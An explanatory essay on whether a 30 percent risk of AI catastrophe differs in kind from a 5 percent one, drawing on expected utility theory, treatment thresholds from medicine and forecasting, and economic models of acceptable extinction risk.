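# Should a 30 percent risk of AI catastrophe be treated differently in kind from a 5 percent one? Risk aversion, probability weighting and thresholds

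## Why expected utility makes a 30 percent risk six times as bad as a 5 percent one

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss, caused by artificial intelligence. Estimates of its probability vary widely. Some people put it near 5 percent and others near 30, and some published estimates are lower or higher still. Suppose Ruth puts it at 5 percent and Karl at 30, and they agree about everything else, including how much humanity would lose and how good the future would be if nothing went wrong. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, Karl's risk is six times as bad as Ruth's, and the two risks differ only in size. This conflicts with the intuition, which is natural to feel, that a risk of nearly one in three is a different kind of problem.

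### Credence, utility and the ratio

Ruth's 5 percent is a credence, which measures how confident a person is in a claim given her evidence. It isn't an observed frequency, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to calculate one from. The mathematics doesn't depend on this interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one could equally use objective chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

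Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, on a scale where differences can be compared. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The theory therefore requires the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking, and a claim like "six times as bad"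 is about the sizes of those gaps.

For the AI case, let G be the utility of the good future and let catastrophe count as zero. A future with catastrophe probability p has the expected utility

(1 − p) × G + p × 0 = (1 − p)G.

If G is 100, the future has an expected value of 95 on Ruth's credence and 70 on Karl's. Without the risk it would be worth 100, so the risk lowers the expected value by pG, which is 5 on Ruth's credence and 30 on Karl's. The second loss is six times the first. Because G cancels when one loss is divided by the other, the ratio stays the same however high the stakes are, even if they include all the generations that might ever live.

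The six-to-one ratio is between the expected losses, 30 and 5, not between the expected utilities, 70 and 95. Losses are the right thing to compare because utility has no natural zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. If catastrophe is worth 50 and the good future 150, the two risky futures are worth 145 and 120 instead of 95 and 70. The ratio between those levels is different, but the losses are still 5 and 30. Doubling every utility makes the losses 10 and 60, and the ratio is six under any such rescaling. It does depend on measuring losses from a risk-free future. If two percentage points of risk were unavoidable, the avoidable parts would be 3 and 28, a ratio of more than nine.

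Utilities derived from one person's preferences cannot be compared with another's without further assumptions, so "Ruth and Karl agree on the stakes" has to mean that they share a utility scale. A reader who finds this dubious can instead imagine a single person who wonders which of the two credences is right, since the arithmetic is the same.

### How bad, what a reduction is worth, and whether to accept

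Under expected utility theory, three easily confused questions about a risk have quite different answers: how bad it is at a given level, what lowering it is worth, and whether to accept it.

| With G = 100 | Ruth (5 percent) | Karl (30 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 95 | 70 |
| Loss due to the risk | 5 | 30 |
| Gain from lowering the risk by one percentage point | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the future if society refuses the risk | not fixed by p | not fixed by p |

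The six-to-one ratio measures only how bad the risk is, not how much it is worth paying to reduce it. Suppose a safety measure would take one percentage point off the probability of catastrophe. The expected value of the future would rise from 0.95G to 0.96G by Ruth's estimate and from 0.70G to 0.71G by Karl's, a gain of 0.01G in both cases. So although Karl thinks the situation is six times as bad as Ruth does, he has no reason to pay more than she would for that reduction. A worse situation may call for more effort, but only if the same effort removes more percentage points when the risk is high, which depends on the measure and not on how bad the risk is.

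Whether to accept the risk also depends on what would happen if society refused it, which (1 − p)G leaves out. Going ahead could be right at 30 percent if the alternative were worth less than 70, and wrong at 5 percent if it were worth 96. Because the choice is yes or no, the answer can change somewhere between 5 and 30 percent even though the badness rises in a straight line with the probability. A person who would tolerate Ruth's risk but refuse Karl's can therefore still be following expected utility theory.

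### The axiom behind the straight line

An old argument for multiplying utility by the probability itself, rather than by its square or some other function of it, is that someone who takes the same bet many times will almost certainly average close to its expected utility. That makes maximising expected utility a good policy for a gambler. The usual objection is that people make many decisions, such as choosing a career or a spouse, only once or a few times. The objection is about as strong as it could be for an extinction risk, because humanity can go extinct only once, which leaves no long run of outcomes to average.

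The better argument starts from conditions on preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences between gambles meet certain conditions must rank those gambles by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. The modern version has four conditions. The first, completeness, means she can compare any two gambles. The second, transitivity, means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. The third, continuity, means that if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to her as B.

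The fourth is independence, which matters most for this result. Suppose a person finds B at least as good as A. Then, for any third prospect C, she must also find a gamble between B and C at least as good as a gamble between A and C at the same odds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* illustrates this with a coin toss. She chooses A or B, and gets her choice if the coin lands heads but C if it lands tails. Since her choice makes no difference on tails, adding the coin should not change which option she picks.

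Linearity follows by the same few steps as the MIT proof if the good future is the best outcome and catastrophe the worst.

1. By continuity, any prospect X is exactly as good as some gamble that yields the good future with probability v(X) and catastrophe otherwise. Take v(X) as the value of X. The good future itself has value 1 and catastrophe has value 0.
2. Now build a mixture that yields X with probability q and another prospect Y with probability 1 − q.
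3. By independence, one can replace X inside the mixture by its matching gamble, and Y by its own, without making the whole any better or worse.
4. Only the good future and catastrophe are left as prizes. Multiplying through, the chance of the good future is q × v(X) + (1 − q) × v(Y). That is the value of the mixture.

The value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. A future with a 30 percent risk mixes catastrophe (value 0) with the good future (value 1), so its value is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If the good future is worth G instead of 1, the value is 0.7G.

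Adding a third outcome shows what "six times as bad" means without utility numbers. This matters because the utility scale was built from exactly such gambles, so the ratio can look like a trick. Let M be a safe but diminished future that Karl finds exactly as good as living with his 30 percent risk. Suppose he is offered a one-in-six chance of M, and the good future otherwise. By independence, replacing M with the 30 percent risk leaves him no better or worse off, and his overall chance of catastrophe is then one sixth of 30 percent, or 5 percent. Ruth's risk is therefore exactly as bad as a one-in-six chance of getting M instead of the good future, while Karl's is as bad as getting M for certain.

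The value of a percentage point is constant for the same reason. The future can be treated as a draw from a hundred tickets, of which five read "catastrophe" for Ruth and thirty for Karl. Someone offers to turn one catastrophe ticket into a good one in exchange for turning one good ticket into M. The other 98 tickets stay as they are, including four catastrophes for Ruth and 29 for Karl. Under independence, those 98 tickets don't affect whether the trade is worth making. So if Ruth and Karl rank gambles over the outcomes the same way, they must both accept the trade or both refuse it, whatever they would have to give up in exchange.

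Continuity also matters here, although it attracts less argument. It implies that for any outcome, however bad, some nonzero chance of it is small enough to accept for a modest gain. Many people say that no chance of death is worth ten dollars, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. Someone who holds that no benefit could justify any chance of extinction rejects continuity. She would find risks of one in a billion, 5 percent and 30 percent all unacceptable.

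Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino, whereas Ruth and Karl have only their credences. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to that case in 1954, deriving both a person's credences and her utilities from her preferences. The sure-thing principle is his theory's counterpart of independence. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, retell Savage's example of a businessman who would want to buy a property if the Republican won the next election, and also if the Democrat won. By this principle, he should buy it without waiting for the result.

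Stated this way, the condition seems hard to deny, and its history suggests that it is easy to overlook. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) traced the first published statements to papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in a single 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. The original book had assumed independence implicitly, by mixing whole classes of equally good gambles instead of single gambles as one would expect, and the economist Malinvaud cleared up the resulting confusion only in 1952. Fishburn and Wakker also observe that the methods of decision analysis based on expected utility are justified only if independence is. The same is true of the six-to-one ratio. Whether rational people must obey the axiom has long been disputed, but both sides agree on what it does. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that argues for dropping it, agrees that this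 is the condition that makes preferences linear in probability.

### Where nonlinearity could enter

One source of risk aversion is the way people value outcomes. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further ducat is worth less to a person the richer he is, so a rich man may sensibly buy a lottery ticket that a pauper should refuse. If the benefits of AI have similarly diminishing returns, G is not as far above a more modest future as the difference in wealth or lifespan suggests. That can change which risks are worth accepting, but a 30 percent risk is still six times as bad as a 5 percent one, because G already includes the diminishing returns and cancels out of the ratio.

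Attitudes to risk can also affect the weight that a probability receives. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which a person applies a "risk function" to probabilities before using them to weight utilities. If the function is a straight line, the theory is equivalent to expected utility. If it curves, a person can be cautious even about a good when she values each unit equally, and the ratio between Karl's loss and Ruth's need not be six. A curved function also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

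A threshold would depart more bluntly from expected utility by giving no weight to risks below a certain probability, whatever the stakes. Someone who set the threshold between 5 and 30 percent would count Karl's risk in full and ignore Ruth's, so there would be no ratio between the two.

The remaining candidate keeps expected utility theory unchanged and depends on how much our actions reduce the risk. A measure that removes a tenth of whatever risk exists lowers Ruth's 5 percent by half a percentage point and Karl's 30 percent by three points. Each point is worth the same to both of them, so the measure is worth six times as much on Karl's credence as on Ruth's.

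## Break-even probabilities: how a cutoff arises without any special weighting

Accepting a risk is a yes-or-no choice, so the right answer can change somewhere between 5 and 30 percent. It changes at the break-even probability, where the two options have equal value.

### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce one

Suppose a society must decide whether to go ahead with a risky technology. Going ahead has an expected utility of (1 − p)G, while refusing brings a safe but more modest future worth S. Going ahead is better if

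(1 − p)G > S, that is, if p < 1 − S/G.

With G at 100 and S at 80, the break-even probability is 20 percent. Going ahead is worth 95 to Ruth, so she accepts the risk, and 70 to Karl, so he refuses. The cutoff depends entirely on how good the safe alternative is. If S were 60, the cutoff would be 40 percent and both would go ahead. If S were 97, it would be 3 percent and both would refuse. The economist Jones (2025) has calculated such cutoffs for developing AI. They range from 33 percent down to 2 percent or less, depending on how fast the benefits diminish.

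Now suppose the risk already exists, and society can pay for a measure that reduces it. Let L be the loss if catastrophe happens, C the cost of the measure, and f the fraction of the risk it removes. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it, society pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − f)L. The measure is worth taking if

C + p(1 − f)L < pL, that is, if p > C/(fL).

Let L be 100, C be 5 and f be 0.5. The cutoff is then 5/50, or 10 percent. Ruth expects the measure to save 2.5, less than its cost of 5, so she rejects it. Karl expects it to save 15, so he takes it.

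The cutoff 1 − S/G is a special case of C/(fL). Refusing the technology removes the whole risk, so f is 1. It also means giving up the good future for the safe one, so C is G − S. The loss in a catastrophe, L, is G, so the cutoff becomes (G − S)/G, which equals 1 − S/G.

The net gain from the measure is 50p − 5, which rises in a straight line with p and crosses zero at 10 percent. It is −0.5 at 9 percent and +0.5 at 11, so someone close to the cutoff loses very little by choosing wrongly. The loss is larger further away, at 2.5 if Ruth buys the measure and 10 if Karl doesn't. A cutoff of this sort is therefore no evidence that the risks above it differ in kind from those below.

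The formula subtracts C in every outcome, but if humanity goes extinct anyway, nobody is left to bear that cost. If the cost matters only in futures where people survive, the expected value with the measure is 95(1 − p/2), which exceeds 100(1 − p) once p is above 5/52.5, or about 9.5 percent. The correction is larger for more costly measures. For one that costs 20, it lowers the cutoff from 40 percent to about 33 percent.

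### The treatment threshold in medicine

Medicine has had a version of this calculation since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further information. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving him untreated, and let H be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it. Treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so the doctor should treat if pB > (1 − p)H. Rearranged, the threshold is

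p = H/(B + H) = 1/(1 + B/H).

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 50 percent. If the benefit is nine times the harm, she should treat above 10 percent. The same formula applies to the AI measure. Its harm when taken needlessly is 5, and its benefit when catastrophe would otherwise come is 45, which is the 50 it saves minus that 5. The ratio is nine, so the cutoff is again 10 percent.

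Djulbegovic and colleagues work through a real case, the drug rivaroxaban for patients who have already had a blood clot. In the trial they use, 7.1 percent of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3 percent on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81 percent. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8 percent. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9 percent. But most patients regard a bleed as only about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the cutoff to 4.4 percent. For a patient who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the cutoff is 0.3 percent. Two patients with the same 5 percent risk can therefore rationally make opposite choices about the drug.

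Many guidelines, by contrast, classify patients by the risk alone. A risk of another clot within five years counts as high if it exceeds 30 percent, intermediate at 15 percent and low at 3 percent or less. Djulbegovic and colleagues say it isn't clear how these levels were calculated. A patient who knows only that the risk is "high" can't decide whether to take the drug, because that decision also depends on the drug's benefits and harms.

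The probability and the loss in the formula must also refer to the same event. If a doctor counts the clots that the drug prevents both as the disease and as its consequences, the recurrence rate enters the calculation twice, and the cutoff for rivaroxaban comes out at an absurd 83 percent. A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose Karl's 30 percent were his probability that people will lose control of a powerful AI system, and he expected one in three such cases to end in catastrophe. The expected loss from losing control would be 33.3 instead of 100, so the cutoff for that event would be 5/(0.5 × 33.3), or 30 percent, which would put him exactly at break-even. Comparing his 30 percent with the 10 percent cutoff for catastrophe would wrongly suggest that the measure was clearly worthwhile.

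Doctors can often order a test before they decide. Pauker and Kassirer added that option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and it splits the single cutoff into two. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment without a test, above the "test-treatment" threshold she should treat without one, and in between she should test. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, writes down the expected cost of each strategy:

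- withholding treatment costs p times the cost of missing a sick patient;
- treating costs 1 − p times the cost of treating a healthy one;
- testing costs the price of the test plus the expected cost of its errors in both directions.

For the AI measure, failing to act when catastrophe is coming costs 45 and acting needlessly costs 5. Suppose a study has a 90 percent chance of being right, whether or not catastrophe is coming. If the study costs 2, the two thresholds are about 6 and 28 percent, so Ruth should do nothing and Karl should take the measure at once. If it costs 0.5, the thresholds are about 2 and 44 percent, and both should commission the study first, so a cheap enough study removes the practical difference between them.

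### The cost-loss model in weather forecasting

People who use weather forecasts face this choice repeatedly. A grower can pay C to protect a crop tonight, or save the money and lose L if frost comes. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this "cost-loss model" back to the early twentieth century. When the forecast probability is p, protection costs C for certain and doing nothing costs pL on average, so the grower should protect if p > C/L. If protection is only partial, L is replaced by the part of the loss that protection can prevent, which is fL in the earlier formula. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with the full rule, which is to protect when p is above C/L, not to protect when it is below, and to do either when the two are equal.

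Richardson lists estimated ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, treats one tenth as typical. If each user received a 5 percent forecast of their own hazard, the raisin grower should protect the crop, but the road authority should not grit the roads. At 30 percent both should act. Richardson concludes that nobody can choose a suitable threshold for a user without knowing that user's ratio, and that an arbitrary threshold can destroy much of a forecast's value.

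Carter presents the rule as the way to minimise expenses over a long series of decisions. For a single choice about extinction, the argument for using it depends instead on the independence axiom.

Money can also be a poor measure of loss. Carter notes that an operator with little capital will want to protect more often than the rule recommends, because a bad run could ruin him. Richardson addresses this by replacing costs with utilities. If the best outcome (no expense) has a utility of 1 and the worst (the full loss) has a utility of 0, the threshold is 1 minus the utility of paying for protection. This is 1 − S/G again, with G set to 1. Someone who dreads the large loss assigns a relatively high utility to paying the small, certain cost, so her threshold is lower than C/L in money, even though she still weights probabilities linearly.

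### One threat, several cutoffs

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013), Stewart and Mueller calculated break-even probabilities for three measures against a repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their net benefit is the probability of a successful attack, times the loss, times the reduction in risk, minus the cost of the measure, which gives the same cutoff of C/(fL). The results are far apart:

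- A second barrier, which blocks the way to the cockpit while its door is open in flight, is worth its cost if the annual probability of an otherwise successful attack exceeds 0.5 percent.
- The programme that arms pilots needs a probability above 2 percent.
- The air marshal service, which cost $1.2 billion a year, needs more than two such attacks a year.

These measures address the same attack and the same potential loss. If Ruth put the annual probability of an attack at 5 percent and Karl put it at 30, both would buy the barriers, arm the pilots and refuse to pay for the marshals at that price.

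The same holds for measures against an AI catastrophe. In the table, which uses made-up measures, L is 100 throughout.

| Measure | Cutoff | Ruth (5 percent) | Karl (30 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, removes half the risk | 2 percent | take it | take it |
| Costs 5, removes half the risk | 10 percent | reject it | take it |
| Costs 20, removes half the risk | 40 percent | reject it | reject it |
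| Costs 5, removes a tenth of the risk | 50 percent | reject it | reject it |

There is therefore no single probability at which AI risk becomes a priority. Unlike a fixed regulatory limit, a break-even point depends on the cost and effectiveness of a particular measure. Ruth and Karl would disagree about a measure only if it cost between 5 and 30 percent of the loss it could prevent. For a measure that halves the risk, that means giving up between 2.5 and 15 percent of the value of the whole good future. That is an enormous sacrifice, and a measure with the same effect that costs much less is worth taking at either credence.

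Higher stakes lower the cutoff further. If L were 10,000 and the measure still cost 5, the cutoff would be 0.1 percent. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi) lists finite costs and benefits among the assumptions of the 1975 treatment model, and this calculation needs the same assumption. If L were infinite, the cutoff would be zero, and society would have to take every measure with any effect, whatever its finite cost.

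The cutoff also depends on the assumption that a measure removes a fraction of the risk. If it removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, there is no cutoff in p.

### Measures that come in degrees

Many precautions can be taken in degrees. Suppose society can repeat the measure that costs 5, and each repetition halves the remaining risk. Karl takes it once to get from 30 percent to 15, which saves 15, and again to get to 7.5 percent, which saves 7.5. A third round would save only 3.75, so he stops after spending 10. Ruth still spends nothing. There are now several cutoffs, at baseline risks of 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. Real measures may not combine so predictably. Stewart and Mueller caution that the layers of aviation security may not work independently, so removing one can change how well the others perform.

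If the steps are small and each costs more than the last, the staircase becomes a slope. The following example is invented to show this, and its numbers are not estimates from any source. Let e be the fraction of the risk that society removes, from 0 to 1, and let the cost of removing it be ke². Society wants to minimise

pL(1 − e) + ke².

One more unit of effort saves pL and costs 2ke, so the best level of effort is e = pL/(2k), where the two are equal. When L is 100 and k is 50, the best level of effort is p.

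| | Ruth (5 percent) | Karl (30 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort (share of the risk removed) | 5 percent | 30 percent |
| Spending | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| Risk that remains | 4.75 percent | 21 percent |

There is no longer a cutoff, and anyone whose credence is above zero, including Ruth, should do something. Karl's credence is six times Ruth's, so he should make six times the effort. Because cost rises with the square of effort, he should spend 36 times as much as she does. That multiple depends on the cost curve. If cost rose with the cube of effort, for example, he should spend about 15 times as much.

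According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. It is often far less, because the last bits of vulnerability cost the most to remove. In the invented example, Ruth spends 2.5 percent of her expected loss and Karl 15 percent. The limit depends on how spending reduces the risk, and with the example's cost curve, spending would exceed it at credences above about 74 percent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of GDP to spend instead of whether to act. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no value placed on future generations.

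A cutoff can remain even when the size of a measure can vary. If each additional bit of effort costs the same, so that removing the whole risk costs 10 and removing half of it costs 5, the best choice is to remove all of it when p is above 10 percent and none of it when p is below. A start-up cost has a similar effect. In the example with rising costs, the net gain from the best effort is 50p², which is 0.125 for Ruth and 4.5 for Karl. If society had to pay 0.5 to set up an agency before it could do anything, the cutoff would again be 10 percent. Ruth should then spend nothing, and Karl should spend 5.

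## Diminishing returns and the risk worth taking for AI's benefits

The break-even probability for accepting a risk is 1 − S/G, where S is the utility of the safe future and G is the utility of the good one. If AI made everyone fifty times richer, G would be less than fifty times S, because each additional gain in wealth would improve people's lives less than the one before. Economists use a measure of risk aversion to describe how quickly these benefits shrink. Depending on the value of that measure, the break-even probability can be close to 100 percent or below 5 percent.

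### Risk aversion in the economist's sense

Suppose a woman can toss a coin that will either double her consumption for life or halve it. On average she would consume 1.25 times as much as she does now. If her utility rises with the logarithm of her consumption, halving it costs her exactly as much as doubling it gains her, so she doesn't mind whether she tosses or not. If her returns diminish faster than that, she refuses. The usual formula is

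u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption and ū is a constant. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c. The number γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If a person becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her as before when γ is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth when it is 3. With a γ of 2, the coin toss is as bad for the woman as losing a fifth of her consumption for certain.

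When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so no number of doublings can add more than 1. For any γ above 1, utility cannot exceed ū, even with infinite consumption.

In all these cases the woman still multiplies each utility by its probability, so the ratio stays six to one. If diminishing returns lower the value of the good future from 100 to 10, Ruth's loss falls from 5 to 0.5 and Karl's from 30 to 3. But the break-even probability changes, because G is now closer to S.

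### A one-off gamble

Jones (2023) used this utility function in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. The figures here come from that working paper rather than the version an economics journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

To weigh extinction against higher consumption, Jones needs to know how good life is now on a scale where death is zero. He uses a standard estimate that the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1, the utility of living today is 6, which determines ū for each value of γ.

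Suppose that refusing AI keeps consumption at today's level, with a utility of 6, while going ahead brings either catastrophe, with a utility of 0, or a permanent 55-fold rise in consumption. With log utility, that rise adds about 4, so the good future is worth 10. Jones doesn't calculate a cutoff for this case, but on these figures the break-even risk of catastrophe is 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. Going ahead is worth 9.5 to Ruth and 7 to Karl, both more than 6, so both accept.

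For γ above 1, the gamble can be made as attractive as possible by letting consumption become unlimited, which takes utility to its ceiling. Today's utility of 6 is 1/(γ − 1) below that ceiling, so G is 6 + 1/(γ − 1), and the break-even probability is

1 − 6/(6 + 1/(γ − 1)) = 1/(1 + 6(γ − 1)).

| γ | Benefit if AI goes well | Utility of the good future | Break-even probability | Ruth (5 percent) | Karl (30 percent) |
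|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's consumption | 10 | 40 percent | accept | accept |
| 2 | unlimited consumption | 7 | 14 percent | accept | refuse |
| 3 | unlimited consumption | 6.5 | 7.7 percent | accept | refuse |
| 5 | unlimited consumption | 6.25 | 4 percent | refuse | refuse |

When offered unlimited consumption, Ruth accepts and Karl refuses if γ is between about 1.4 and 4.2. Both accept if γ is lower and refuse if it is higher. When γ is 1 or less, unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

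The break-even probability also depends on how good life is today. With a γ of 2, it would be 25 percent if a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, and 7.7 percent if a year of life were worth twelve. Income matters for the same reason. Someone who consumes half the American average has a utility of 5 on this scale and a break-even probability of 29 percent for unlimited consumption. For someone who consumes twice the average, the probability is 7 percent. Jones likewise expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble on AI than richer ones, since they have more to gain from higher living standards.

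### Why Jones's own cutoffs are lower

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. When the AI stops, consumption stays at the level it has reached. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

At the start, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a 1 percent chance of death is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The growth is worth 10 percent, so it makes sense to begin. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, because extra consumption adds less utility. It makes sense to stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the risk then cancels out the 10 percent gain.

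| γ | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain is still only 10 percent. Society should then stop at once, whatever γ is. The answer changes at a risk of about 1.7 percent a year, and Jones says 1 and 2 percent are both within the range of reasonable uncertainty.

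The first row has the same 55-fold rise as the one-off gamble, but society accepts a total risk of 33 percent instead of 40 because it can stop once another year is no longer worth the risk, well before the whole gamble breaks even. After 40 years, the expected utility is 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, which is still better than the 6 from never starting. Expected utility would fall back to 6 after about 95 years of use, when the total risk would be 61 percent.

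Jones's second model is closer to the one-off gamble. Society accepts or refuses a single risk of extinction, and if it survives, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. If society refuses, consumption still grows by 2 percent a year. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent |
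| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent |

With a γ of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1 percent here, half the 14 percent of the one-off gamble. The cutoff is lower because the 2 percent growth that continues without AI also moves people towards the utility ceiling of 7, only more slowly. Jones discounts the future by 2 percent a year, half for impatience, net of new births, and half for the chance of dying. With that discounting, the safe future has an average utility of 6.5, so the cutoff is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent. If AI brings 10 percent growth instead of infinite consumption, the good future averages 6.83, and the cutoff is 4.9 percent.

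Ordinary growth also narrows the range of γ for which Ruth and Karl should disagree. With infinite consumption on offer, that range is now about 1.3 to 2.3. At a γ of 3, they should disagree about the one-off gamble, but both should refuse once ordinary growth is included.

A society that refuses AI today might also develop it more safely later. Jones leaves this possibility out of his calculations, but he says it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. In the one-off gamble with a γ of 2, suppose refusing leaves an even chance of safely reaching unlimited consumption later. If the delay itself causes no loss, S rises from 6 to 6.5, and the break-even probability again halves, to 7.1 percent.

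### How close today's life is to the ceiling

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached much lower figures with a similar method. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. It either causes extinction immediately or raises growth to as much as 40 percent a year, while growth without it is 1.75 percent. With 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable risks are:

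| γ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent |
| 2 | about 0.001 percent |

One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table and later discussion give 0.28 percent. Growiec and Prettner consider a γ of 1.5 realistic. If they are right, Ruth should refuse as firmly as Karl, since even her risk is about 18 times the acceptable level.

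Most of the gap between these results and Jones's comes from where the utility scale starts. Growiec and Prettner give a life at bare subsistence a utility of zero, the same as extinction. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With a γ of 1.5, people today would already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so even infinite consumption could add only about half a percent.

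This implies a very high value of life. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for American consumption. Jones uses $250,000, based on estimates of what a life is worth. With a γ of 2, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Values so far above those estimates are a good reason not to treat 0.28 percent as the consequence of ordinary risk aversion. With log utility, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption in their model, and the acceptable risk is similar to Jones's.

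On the Growiec and Prettner scale, Ruth accepts and Karl refuses only if γ is between about 1.05 and 1.23. Growiec and Prettner say that most estimates for individuals are above 1, and they treat 0.7 to 2 as a range that comfortably covers the reasonable ones. Because that range is much wider, the evidence on γ can't settle whether Ruth and Karl should act differently. If γ is 1.5, they choose differently in the one-off gamble, where the break-even probability is 25 percent, but make the same choice here.

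Applying these estimates to extinction is also a problem because one number in the utility function, γ, determines both how evenly people want to spread their consumption over time and how much extinction risk they should accept. Growiec and Prettner point out that the two attitudes may not go together, and they advise caution about their results. They also suspect that the few political leaders and company heads likely to make the decision have unusually low risk aversion. On their figures, someone with a γ of 1 would accept a 45 percent risk on behalf of a public that, with a γ of 1.5, would accept at most 0.28 percent.

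When utility has a ceiling, faster growth adds little to the risk worth taking. In one model with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 1.5, raising AI-driven growth from 5 to 40 percent a year only increases the acceptable risk from 0.11 to 0.30 percent. With log utility, which has no ceiling, the acceptable risk increases from 9 to 53 percent.

Caring more about the future also has opposite effects in the two cases. If the discount rate falls from 3 to 0.2 percent, the acceptable risk at 30 percent growth rises from 45 to 88 percent with log utility, which has no ceiling, but falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent with a γ of 1.5, which does. The advantage of faster growth keeps increasing when there is no ceiling. When there is one, ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it, so AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction destroys everything that would have come afterwards.

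### When the benefit is longer life

So far, the only benefit considered has been higher consumption. Jones finds that the cutoffs are much higher if AI also helps people live longer. He assumes AI halves the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent for a γ of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for a γ of 3.

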